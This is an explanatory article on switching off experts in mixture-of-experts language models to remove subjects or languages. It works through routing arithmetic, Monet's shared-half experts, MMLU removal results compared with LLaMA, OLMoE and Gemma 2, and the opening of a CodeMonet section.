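# Removing subjects, languages or toxic behaviour from mixture-of-experts language models by switching off experts

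## How mixture-of-experts models work and what switching off an expert means

In a mixture-of-experts language model, much of the network consists of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of text. Developers can therefore enlarge the model without a matching rise in the computation it spends on each word. Large models now usually use this design. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts.

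If a language, a subject such as biology, or a tendency to produce toxic text were confined to its own experts, a developer could remove it by switching those experts off, without changing the rest of the model. Researchers have tried this on Monet, which has hundreds of thousands of tiny experts in each layer, and on ordinary models such as OLMoE, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Each attempt can be judged by how much of the target the model loses, what else it loses, and whether the lost ability returns after further training.

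### The expert layer

Language models represent each token (a word or fragment of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received, so each token's vector is a running sum of contributions from all the layers so far.

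In a mixture-of-experts model, most or all layers have a set of feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single one. A small network called the router determines which experts run. The computation for a token with vector h, leaving out a normalisation step, is as follows.

1. The router multiplies h by a learned matrix, which gives one raw score zᵢ for each expert i.
2. The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
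3. The router picks the k experts with the highest pᵢ. The others do not run for this token.
4. Many routers then divide each chosen pᵢ by the sum of the chosen ones, so that the k weights again sum to one. The resulting weight gᵢ is the expert's routing score.
5. Each chosen expert processes h, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to h.

In one line, with E for an expert's output and the sum running over the k chosen experts:

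output = h + S(h) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

S(h) is the output of any shared experts, which run on every token regardless of which experts the router picks. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed them to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the other experts would not each have to store a copy. Many models have no shared experts, so their S(h) is zero.

Models differ in how many experts they divide each layer into. According to *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026), Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of 8 experts per layer, OLMoE 8 of 64, Qwen3-30B-A3B 8 of 128, and the two GPT-OSS models 4 of 32 and 4 of 128. The larger GPT-OSS model has 4,608 experts across all its layers and runs 144 of them for each token.

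### Masking the top expert

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one token passing through a layer of four experts with k = 2. The table follows that example, with raw scores that produce the paper's softmax values.

| Expert | Raw score | Softmax | Routing score, all experts available | Routing score, expert 1 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0 |
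| 2 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With every expert available, the router picks experts 1 and 2, whose softmax values are 0.40 and 0.30. Dividing each by their sum, 0.70, gives weights of 0.571 and 0.429. If a researcher masks expert 1, barring it from use but leaving its weights in the model, the router picks experts 2 and 3 instead. Their softmax values are 0.30 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.600 and 0.400.

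Suppose that, for one number in the output vector, experts 1, 2 and 3 would produce 10, 2 and −4. The layer originally adds 0.571 × 10 + 0.429 × 2, or about 6.6. After masking, it adds 0.600 × 2 + 0.400 × (−4), or −0.4. Besides removing expert 1's contribution, masking gives expert 2 more weight and runs expert 3, which the router would not normally have selected for this token.

*GEAR²* (2026) instead lets the router still select the deleted expert and leaves the other experts' routing scores unchanged, so the deleted expert's share of the layer's output is missing. In the example, the layer would add only 0.429 × 2, or about 0.9. Researchers who compress models often fill such gaps, for instance with the deleted expert's average output. Two studies that switch off the same experts can therefore end up with different models.

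The change in the weights matters as well as the change of expert. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) splits the total error into a substitution part (another expert runs) and a renormalisation part (the remaining experts' weights change), and argues that the second is usually small because the replacement expert tends to have scored just below the selection cutoff. Ali and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes a router trained to rescale its chosen weights. Mixtral and Qwen3 have such routers, but OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite do not. In the example, their weights would be 0.4 and 0.3 before masking and 0.3 and 0.2 after. If the software instead applies the softmax only to the remaining experts, as is common, the weights after masking become 0.5 and 0.333. This inflates the weights by a factor of 1/(1 − P), where P is the softmax share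 of the removed experts, so the problem is smaller when a researcher masks only a few rarely used experts. Ali and colleagues found that applying the softmax this way lowered the two models' average accuracy over nine tasks by 0.8 to 8.5 points, with between a quarter and three quarters of the experts removed. Some of the damage in an experiment on OLMoE may therefore come from how the weights are calculated rather than from losing what the removed experts had learned.

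Switching off an expert also affects later layers, since each receives a changed input. Ye and colleagues split each token's vector into the part that a layer's router can read and the part that it cannot. The unreadable part was the best predictor of which expert the next layer would pick, at roughly 65–75% accuracy, which suggests that experts in one layer produce the signal that drives routing in the next. Masking an expert in layer 5 can therefore change which experts run in layer 6 and above. Expert selection can also shift in this way during training.

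The damage from switching off experts depends on how deep in the model they are. Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) tested this in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*. They had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers of 256 experts each, translate computer code after masking the 40% of experts with the smallest weights in different parts of the model. When they masked experts in the first ten layers, 64 of 100 outputs were the same as or close to the unmasked model's. When they masked the same number in the last ten, 80 were. The comparison counts some acceptable rewrites as failures, but it does so for both groups of layers.

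### Four kinds of intervention

"Switching off" covers several operations, and they differ in what happens to the model's weights.

| Intervention | What happens to the weights | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Nothing; the router cannot pick the expert | Lift the mask |
| Pruning | The expert's weights leave the model | Restore them from a copy |
| Expert steering | Nothing; chosen experts' scores go up or down at run time | Stop adjusting the scores |
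| Unlearning | Further training changes them | Restore the old weights from a copy |

Sharma and colleagues masked experts by setting their raw scores to a large negative number before the router chose, then checked that the masked experts never ran. They also tried subtracting 2 or 5 from an expert's raw score, which makes the expert less likely to run without excluding it and is already a form of expert steering. Fayyaz and colleagues steer by setting an expert's score just above the highest in the layer to activate it, or just below the lowest to deactivate it. In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a fixed set of numbers, which they call a "steering mask", to the raw scores. Despite its name, this mask shifts the router's choices without necessarily excluding any expert.

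The table's last column matters most when other people hold the weights. A company that runs a masked model on its own servers controls the mask, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the mask. Pruning prevents people from switching the experts back on, as long as no unpruned copy is in circulation, but it does not prevent further training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to get round its refusals, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access.

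Masking or pruning routed experts leaves the rest of the model's weights unchanged, including attention, the embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back), any shared experts and all the other routed experts. Whatever these parts contribute to a subject therefore remains even after every expert associated with that subject is removed. In gpt-oss-120b, attention makes up nearly a fifth of the roughly 5.1 billion parameters that act on any one token, though it holds only 0.96 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters. The embeddings hold 1.16 billion, and the feed-forward part, which contains the experts, holds 114.7 billion.

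### Measures of success

Target loss is the fall in performance on what the intervention aims to remove. Collateral loss is the fall on everything else. Selectivity is target loss divided by average collateral loss, and it gives a rough way to compare cases. If a model's biology score falls from 65% to 45% and its other subjects fall by 2.5 points on average, the target loss is 20 points and the selectivity is 8. A selectivity near 1 means that the intervention damaged the target and everything else about equally. When collateral loss is close to zero, a fraction of a point of noise can double the ratio, so readers need to see the two losses as well.

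Relearning is the return of a removed ability after fine-tuning, which is a further and usually short round of training. Fast relearning is a sign that the intervention blocked access to the ability but left much of what supports it in the model.

Most of the experiments measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options scores about 25%, which sets a floor. The biology score in the example was 40 points above that floor, so a 20-point fall removed half of what the test could detect. At 25%, the test would no longer detect any knowledge. The floor also distorts measurements of collateral loss, because a subject that starts at 30% can lose only about 5 points, however badly the intervention damages it. Small changes near the floor mean little. When Ali and colleagues removed three quarters of the experts from a model called Granite, it scored within 2.4 points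 of guessing. They cautioned that most of one apparent improvement there came from a single yes/no test and might reflect a bias towards one answer.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage. Ali and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from each of three models and replaced each removed expert with its average output. The models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5–65% of their score on school mathematics problems and 0–17% on writing code. Researchers who check for collateral loss only with multiple-choice questions could therefore conclude that a removal did no other harm, even if the model can no longer write a working program.

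### Polysemantic experts

Removing a subject by switching off experts assumes that the subject has experts of its own. An expert is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. If the same expert handles biology and contract law, switching it off to remove biology also affects contract law. A subject may also use many experts a little. Switching off a few of them then doesn't remove the subject, and switching off all of them harms whatever else they handle.

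*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives reasons to expect experts to be polysemantic, meaning that each handles several unrelated topics. Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Those topics could be related, which would make the expert a specialist in a broad field, but the paper gives two arguments for unrelated ones. Unrelated topics seldom occur together, so they interfere less inside one expert. Developers also usually train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and when a training batch covers only a few subjects, that pressure scatters each subject across many experts.

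They tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into features that people can interpret. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. A specialist's features would all fall into one cluster, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so experts are somewhat more coherent than chance but far from single-topic. These figures come from only one late layer in each model, and the clusters are finer than school subjects, so several of an expert's eleven clusters could all belong to biology.

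Counts of which experts run on which texts give different results for different models. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) found that Mixtral used its experts in nearly the same proportions for research papers written in the typesetting language LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. A synthetic mathematics dataset was the only one that differed noticeably, and only slightly. *OLMoE* (2024) measures the share of a field's tokens that go to a given expert, which would be 12.5% if OLMoE's router spread them evenly. OLMoE's shares were clearly different from 12.5% for some fields, while Mixtral's stayed close to its own even share of 25%. A model's design and training history evidently affect how it distributes text among experts, so a result on one model may not carry over to another.

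Ali and colleagues used mathematics problems to decide which half of OLMoE's experts to remove, and the pruned model kept 97% of its mathematics score. OLMoE can therefore do mathematics nearly as well with half of its experts. Removing mathematics would require the model to do everything else without the experts it uses for mathematics, and the experiment does not show that it can.

Some researchers are more optimistic that whole experts can be interpreted. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary feed-forward networks, and argues that a whole expert can be treated as an interpretable module because the router sends it only a restricted range of tokens. The step from neurons to experts is an inference, though, and an expert whose neurons each represent one concept can still represent many concepts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts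 Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that the most important neurons for two samples from the same field overlapped by 67.5–81.0%, against 18.9–36.7% for samples from different fields, and that differences in routing did not account for the gap. Subjects are therefore partly separated by neurons within experts, which masking a whole expert cannot target selectively. Ye and colleagues consider single experts polysemantic but find that the sequence of experts a token visits over several layers groups tokens by meaning. Masking one expert would then break every sequence that includes it.

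One possible remedy is to use more, smaller experts. Dai and colleagues argued in 2024 that with only 8 or 16 experts per layer, each has to learn very different kinds of knowledge, so they split theirs into smaller ones. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that in an image classifier with 32 experts, a single expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, each came steadily closer to handling a single class of image. Monet applies the same approach to a language model, with far more experts.

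## Monet: removing academic subjects from a model of many tiny experts

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, which found that experts in an image classifier became more single-purpose as their number grew, also defines what a perfectly removable expert would look like. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINO, to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, with a layer of experts at or just before the output. They then set one expert's weights to zero at a time and recorded what fraction of its accuracy each class lost. In the ideal case, one class loses all of its accuracy and the other 999 lose none. An expert's score is the distance between its actual losses and that ideal:

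p = √((1 − d₁)² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

Here d₁ is the fraction of accuracy lost by the class that loses most, and the other terms are the fractions lost by the remaining classes. A perfect expert scores 0, and an expert whose removal halves the accuracy of two classes scores about 0.71. An expert that handles only one class but shares it with several other experts also scores badly. If removing it lowers the class's accuracy by only a tenth, it scores 0.9. The score therefore depends both on whether an expert handles only one class and on whether it is the only expert that handles that class. Removing a subject requires only the first property, as long as the developer can find every expert that handles the subject.

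The evidence from language was weaker. The researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 with 256 experts per layer, but judged its experts only by looking at examples. One expert responded to compound adjectives and another to equality and comparison operators. *The Expert Strikes Back* similarly describes the experts in ordinary models as specialising in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in fields like biology, so removing a field might require finding many of these experts.

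### Building 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) trained language models from scratch with 262,144 experts in every layer. An earlier design called PEER allowed a million experts per layer, but it stored each one separately. In a model whose token vectors are 2,048 numbers long, a million separate experts take up 4.3 billion parameters per layer, even if each has only one neuron.

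Monet instead stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can combine with any second half to form an expert (512 × 512 = 262,144). In the horizontal variant, the first half reads the token's vector and the second half writes the output. The expert made from first half i and second half j computes

Eᵢⱼ(h) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢh + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where h is the token's vector. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the matrix Uᵢ turns h into 16 numbers. The function σ sets the negative ones to zero and squares the rest, and the matrix Vⱼ turns the result back into a full-length vector. The vectors bᵢ and cⱼ are learned constants. The 1,024 halves take up about 34 million parameters per layer. Storing 262,144 experts of the same size separately would take about 17 billion.

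The vertical variant cuts each expert lengthwise. Each half has eight neurons of its own and writes half of the output vector, but it also reads the other half's neurons. If uᵢ stands for the output of the left half's neurons and wⱼ for the output of the right half's, then, leaving out constants,

first part of the output = Pᵢuᵢ + Qᵢwⱼ

second part of the output = Rⱼuᵢ + Sⱼwⱼ

with P and Q belonging to the left half and R and S to the right.

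The router works on halves too. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has eight routing heads, which are small routers working side by side. Each head scores the 512 first halves and the 512 second halves separately and keeps only the highest of each. An expert's routing score is the product of its two halves' weights, gᵢⱼ = g¹ᵢ × g²ⱼ. Suppose that a head gives first halves 1 and 2 weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and second halves 3 and 4 weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Four experts then run:

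| Expert | Calculation | Routing score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| (1, 4) | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 |
| (2, 3) | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| (2, 4) | 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.12 |

A single head can't choose experts (1, 3) and (2, 4) without also running (1, 4) and (2, 3). An explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Monet*, gives this as the reason for having several heads, since one can pick (1, 3) while another picks (2, 4). The number of active experts varies widely between tokens. In an example from dmis-lab's *Monet* (2024), the research group's code repository, each token of the phrase "City and County of San Francisco" has between 11 and 102 experts with a combined routing score above 0.01. To save memory, four consecutive layers share one set of routing scores, so a model with 24 layers has six routing groups.

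Park and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. The uniformity loss pushes the router to use all the halves equally over many tokens. The ambiguity loss pushes each head to put all its weight on one half for each token. It is the average of 1 − max g, where max g is the largest weight that a head gives to any half.

Strengthening these terms makes the router concentrate more weight on its favourite half. On average, that half received 39% of a head's weight without the terms, 50% at the strength Park and colleagues used, and 74% at five times that strength. They chose the middle setting because it had the best benchmark average (51.0%, against 50.2% for the strongest setting). They did not report whether more concentrated routing separates subjects better, which would matter more for removal than a difference of 0.8 points on general benchmarks.

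The LessWrong post argues that experts cannot both specialise and share the work equally, because some topics are much more common than others. Lasy and colleagues made the related argument that, in ordinary models, the pressure to balance the load scatters a subject over many experts. Monet also applies this pressure, though only weakly.

The same post points out that the 512 first halves and 512 second halves, laid side by side, form one feed-forward network of the usual size. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, that network has 8,192 neurons in 512 blocks of 16. On this reading, the 262,144 experts are different ways of connecting the same 8,192 neurons. Monet computes every half for every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero, so it doesn't save computation the way mixture-of-experts models usually do.

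### The price in quality

To test whether the design lowers accuracy, Park and colleagues trained models with LLaMA's architecture, which has no experts, on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks. Zero-shot prompts contain no worked examples, and five-shot prompts contain five.

| Approximate size | Test | LLaMA | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
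|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | Zero-shot | 46.3% | 44.6% | 45.3% |
| 0.8 billion | Five-shot | 49.2% | 46.6% | 48.5% |
| 1.4 billion | Zero-shot | 48.4% | 46.3% | 47.8% |
| 1.4 billion | Five-shot | 51.8% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 billion | Zero-shot | 52.0% | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion | Five-shot | 56.7% | 53.5% | 55.0% |

The vertical variant trails LLaMA by 0.6 to 1.7 points and the horizontal variant by 1.7 to 3.2. The comparison slightly favours Monet, because its routers make it larger. At the middle size, Monet has 1.465 billion parameters to LLaMA's 1.345 billion and uses about 8% more computation. The gap doesn't close as the models grow, and the vertical variant trails by the most at the largest size, in the five-shot test. Still, losing one or two points is a modest sacrifice if it lets developers remove subjects cleanly.

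### Deleting a subject's experts

Park and colleagues tested removal on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They grouped its 57 subjects into 14 broader ones and measured how strongly the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet routed each subject to each expert. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for the next-highest subject. They then switched off one subject's experts at a time and retested the model on all 14 subjects. Experts assigned to no subject counted as generalists and were left on.

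The table gives the results from the paper's appendix, which agree with the changes in its main heat map. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain. The share of experts masked is calculated from the paper's counts across all six routing groups.

| Subject | Experts masked | Score before | Score after | Target loss | Average loss in the other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1.9% | 29.56% | 24.08% | 5.5 | 0.28 |
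| Biology | 2.5% | 40.46% | 35.80% | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Business | 1.5% | 47.51% | 42.90% | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| Engineering | 1.5% | 33.79% | 29.66% | 4.1 | 0.06 |
| Health | 4.0% | 38.54% | 35.33% | 3.2 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | 1.1% | 25.33% | 22.23% | 3.1 | −0.03 |
| Psychology | 1.1% | 39.93% | 37.34% | 2.6 | 0.21 |
| Economics | 1.7% | 31.26% | 28.94% | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| History | 7.5% | 39.29% | 37.16% | 2.1 | 0.21 |
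| Philosophy | 1.7% | 37.86% | 36.35% | 1.5 | 0.24 |
| Physics | 1.4% | 31.30% | 30.09% | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Computer science | 1.8% | 28.30% | 27.25% | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| Law | 3.0% | 32.08% | 31.27% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Other | 0.7% | 37.22% | 36.85% | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The average target loss is 2.7 points and the average collateral loss is 0.18, which gives a selectivity of about 15. This ratio is high even though the target loss is small, because the collateral loss is much smaller.

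In 13 of the 14 subjects, masking the subject's own experts lowered its score more than masking any other subject's experts did. The exception is "Other", a catch-all category. This pattern is very unlikely to be chance, because if the masks had damaged the model at random, each subject's score would have had a one in fourteen chance of falling most under its own mask.

The amount of knowledge the masks removed is less impressive. Before masking, the model averaged 35.2% over the 14 subjects, only about ten points above guessing. Masking a subject lowered the score on that subject by an average of 2.7 points, about a quarter of that margin. In the four subjects where the model scored highest (business, biology, psychology and history), it kept between 70% and 85% of its margin above guessing. With biology masked, for example, it still scored 35.8% on biology.

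The chemistry score fell to just below 25%, the level expected from guessing, so the test no longer detected any chemistry knowledge. But the model had started less than five points above that level. In mathematics it started at 25.3%, so there was no measurable knowledge to remove, and the fall to 22.2% probably reflects a change in how the model guesses.

Some of the losses are based on very few questions. Engineering has only 145, so its loss of 4.1 points amounts to six answers. Some scores also move by a point or more when the researchers mask a different subject, which should leave them unchanged. The computer science score rose in 12 of 13 such tests, by up to 1.7 points, which is more than it fell when they masked computer science itself. The unmasked model's computer science score of 28.3% was probably a little low by chance.

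The average collateral loss partly cancels these gains against the losses. In absolute terms, scores outside the target subject changed by about 0.55 points on average, three times the reported 0.18. Most of this may be noise, but some of the larger side effects make sense. Masking chemistry lowered the biology score by 2.4 points, and masking biology lowered the health score by 1.9.

In four cases, masking harmed at least one other subject more than the target. Masking the law experts lowered scores by 0.8 points in law, 1.1 in business and 1.4 in engineering. Masking the experts for "Other" lowered scores by 0.4 points in that group, 1.0 in chemistry and 1.4 in engineering. Masking the physics experts lowered scores by 1.2 points in physics and 1.7 in chemistry. Masking the computer science experts lowered scores by 1.1 points in computer science, 1.8 in business and 2.1 in engineering.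 The LessWrong post gives computer science as its example of a subject that Monet can lose with little effect on others, but computer science has the lowest selectivity of the 14 subjects, at about 2.

### Why so much of each subject remained

The rule for choosing experts partly explains the result. An expert used equally for biology and health is assigned to neither, so it stays on when either subject is removed. This limits the damage to neighbouring subjects, but it also leaves in place whatever the removed subject shares with them. Performance on physics, which overlaps with chemistry, engineering and mathematics, fell little when its experts were removed. About two thirds of Monet's experts were not assigned to any subject.

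The number of masked experts does not predict the damage either. History had by far the most, 7.5% of the total, and lost 2.1 points, while engineering had only 1.5% and lost 4.1 points. An expert can respond strongly to historical text without holding the facts tested in a history exam. It might process dates or the names of monarchs.

The appendix gives examples of experts labelled by subject, and some fit their labels better than others. One biology expert responds to words for plants and animals. Another responds to text about extinct and threatened species, but also to the word fragment "tort" in "tortoiseshell", "tortured" and "tortilla", so masking this expert would remove little biology. The paper's best-known examples are more specific. One expert responds to "Bay" in place names such as the Bay Area, and a different one responds to the same letters in "Bayesian". The LessWrong post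 notes that the paper doesn't report how many experts are this specific, so readers can't tell whether the examples are typical. Park and colleagues call their selection criteria basic and expect better ones to follow.

The paper also does not specify which text the researchers used to measure routing, but a remark that OLMoE had no specialised experts for the subjects "in MMLU" suggests that they used the MMLU exam questions. If so, they chose the experts and measured the damage on the same questions. Some of those experts could be tied to the wording of the exam, and switching them off would then do less damage on new questions about the same subject.

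A larger model would make a better test. The vertical form of the 4.1-billion-parameter Monet scored 38.0% on MMLU, 13 points above guessing, compared with ten for the 1.4-billion model, but the subject results cover only the smaller model. Park and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the masked models to see whether they regained the subjects. One commenter on the LessWrong post, who had tried similar removals with sparse autoencoders, found the subject results moderately promising but a little rushed, and was more impressed by the removal of programming languages.

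### Comparisons with Gemma, OLMoE and LLaMA

Park and colleagues ran the same exam on three other models after removing what they judged to be the equivalent parts. The table averages their appendix figures over the 14 subjects. Its last column counts the subjects in which the score fell more when that subject was removed than when any other was. By chance, this count would be about one.

| Model | Average score before | Target loss | Collateral loss | Selectivity | Hurt most by own removal |
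|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion | 35.2% | 2.7 | 0.18 | 15 | 13 of 14 |
| LLaMA, 1.3 billion | 35.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3 of 14 |
| OLMoE | 43.1% | 4.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemma 2, compared with the original model | 43.4% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2 of 14 |
| Gemma 2, compared with autoencoders in place | 39.5% | 0.3 | 0.05 | about 5 | 2 of 14 |

Gemma 2 appears twice because the published comparison is misleading. Gemma 2 is a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and Gemma Scope is a set of sparse autoencoders trained on it. To suppress a feature, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal vectors with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect, so using it lowered the average score by 3.9 points even with every feature left in.

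The published losses compare the final scores with those of the original Gemma 2, so they include the reconstruction damage. Compared with the model that already had the autoencoders in place, suppressing a subject's features lowered that subject's score by only 0.3 points on average. The biology score rose slightly, from 49.1% to 49.3%. The losses that the heat map shows across all subjects therefore came almost entirely from inserting the autoencoders.

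The LessWrong post makes the same guess, suggesting that the researchers had run the model through all of its autoencoders and let the errors build up. The commenter who had worked on similar removals reported the same kind of drop. The result is weak evidence of how well sparse autoencoders could remove a subject under a better procedure, such as editing only the chosen feature's contribution and keeping the rest of the original vector.

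None of OLMoE's experts met the rule that a subject's routing probability be twice the runner-up's, so the researchers removed the expert that each subject activated most, even if other subjects also used it. If they removed one expert in each layer, that is 1 of 64, or 1.6%, close to Monet's average of 2.3%. But higher collateral loss was to be expected in OLMoE because its rule, unlike Monet's, didn't exclude experts with several uses.

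OLMoE had also trained on 5 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Monet, and had more knowledge to lose. As a share of each model's margin above guessing, the target losses are about equal, at 27% for OLMoE and 26% for Monet. The collateral losses differ much more, at 12% for OLMoE and 2% for Monet.

One OLMoE result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that ordinary models mix their subjects too thoroughly for clean removal. Masking the computer science experts lowered the score on that subject from 39.5% to 30.0%, and scores on the other 13 by only 0.4 points on average. This is the largest loss for any single targeted subject in the Monet and OLMoE tests, with a selectivity of about 24. Masking the law experts was more typical of OLMoE's failures, lowering law by 8.0 points but also the other subjects by 5.0.

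LLaMA is the fairest comparison, since it was trained on the same text, is nearly the same size and started from nearly the same score. The researchers suppressed individual neurons in LLaMA according to how strongly each subject activated them. They labelled an average of 6% of neurons as belonging to each subject, or 84% of all neurons over the 14 subjects, compared with 32% of Monet's experts. The LLaMA removals were therefore more than twice as large, which may explain part of the higher collateral loss. Even so, LLaMA's target loss was slightly lower than Monet's, and only three subjects lost more from their own removal than from any other subject's. This is good evidence that Monet separates subjects better than an ordinary network of the same size. To show how much better, the researchers would need to remove equal shares of both models, or keep removing until both had lost the same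 amount of the target.

### What deletion means when experts share their weights

A single expert cannot be pruned from Monet, even though Park and colleagues write of deleting and purging experts, because every weight belongs to more than one expert. In the earlier routing example, first half 1 is part of expert (1, 3) and 511 others, so erasing its weights would remove all 512.

A comment on the LessWrong post quotes one of Monet's authors on what the team did instead. They multiplied out the routing scores of all 262,144 pairs, set the scores of the chosen pairs to zero, and computed the layer from the full list. This masking takes much more memory and computation, because it needs 262,144 weights per routing head, while the model normally needs 1,024 (512 for each kind of half). The author described this as a current limitation and said that the team was working on more efficient code.

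In the example, masking expert (1, 3) removes a routing score of 0.42. The paper mentions no rescaling of the remaining scores, which would then stay at 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. No substitute expert runs either, because the head has already chosen its halves, so Monet's layer produces less output. An ordinary router would replace a masked expert with the next best one.

Part of the masked expert also stays active because other experts share it. Expert (1, 4), for example, still runs and uses the same first half. In the horizontal variant, masking removes only the connection between first half 1 and second half 3, so first half 1 still detects the same features.

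The vertical variant retains more. One part of each expert's output, Pᵢuᵢ, depends only on the left half, so it is identical in every expert that contains that half. Masking reduces the total weight of P₁u₁ from 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70 to 0.28, so 40% of this contribution remains, through expert (1, 4). The subject test appears to have used the vertical variant, because that variant's MMLU score of 35.2% matches the average before masking, while the horizontal variant scored 33.8%.

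How much survives depends on how many of a half's combinations are masked. Removing biology masked about 6,600 pairs in each routing group, an average of 13 of each half's 512 combinations. Removing history masked an average of about 39. The masked pairs probably cluster on certain halves, so some halves lose many more combinations than that. Even so, nearly all the neurons behind a subject stay in use for other purposes, which may be another reason why most of the biology score survived.

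This makes Monet less useful to a developer who wants to publish a model without a certain subject, since anyone with the weights could remove the mask. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested training a version in which each routing head picks a single expert. Changing one expert's score would then not affect the others, which would make steering simpler, but the experts would still share their weights.

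### Later work on single-purpose experts

No other group appears to have published a replication of the subject test, although dmis-lab has released trained models in all three sizes and both variants. The repository's instructions show how to read out every expert's routing score but not how to mask an expert, so anyone repeating the test would have to reconstruct that step.

Researchers have kept looking for designs with more interpretable experts. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, group Monet with MoE-X, a 2025 design that treats the experts as parts of one wide, mostly inactive network. Their own model gives the routers a separate memory that records how earlier layers influenced each routing decision. The model does not require experts to have a recognisable meaning, so it would help explain why an expert ran rather than find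 the experts for biology.

*Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on LessWrong, describes a more direct successor built on both PEER and Monet. Its experts are tiny and have separate weights, which would avoid the problem of shared halves, and a router first chooses among pools of them. The pools came to specialise in areas such as computer code, biomedical text and academic citations without being directed to. To remove a subject, it could be more natural to switch off a pool than a single expert. However, the models have fewer than a billion parameters and were trained for less than a day on one or two graphics processors, and the author does not claim to have shown that each expert has a single purpose.

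A comment on that post describes a problem that also applies to Monet. When several experts run at once, a model can store meanings in their combinations. Suppose one expert running alone stands for "dog", another for "cat", and both together for "bird". Each looks single-purpose in most contexts, but masking the "dog" expert would also turn every "bird" into a "cat". The post's author, whose model runs up to 12 experts per layer for each token, proposed checking whether experts that often run together do so in patterns that can't be predicted from how each behaves separately. Monet runs dozens at a time, so the same check on its released models would show whether masking one subject's experts also disturbs concepts that depend on combinations.

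## Removing one language: programming languages and human languages

When Park and colleagues masked the experts for an academic subject, Monet kept most of its knowledge of that subject. Masking the experts for a programming language had a much larger effect. A version of Monet trained on code solved almost none of the Python exercises once its Python experts were masked, while its scores in five other languages fell by about one point on average.

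### Six programming languages in CodeMonet

CodeMonet has 1.4 billion parameters and the same design as Monet. Park and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of source code in about 86 programming languages. They tested it on MultiPL-E, a benchmark of short programming exercises in 22 languages, and kept the six languages in which it scored highest. They identified each language's experts with the same rule they had used for subjects, then masked one language's experts at a time and retested all six languages.

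Each exercise gives the model a function's name and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the function, and the benchmark runs it against a set of tests. Park and colleagues had the model attempt each exercise 200 times at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0.8 the attempts differ.

The score is pass@100, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts passes every test. If c of the 200 attempts pass, the usual estimate for that exercise is

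pass@100 = 1 − C(200 − c, 100) / C(200, 100)

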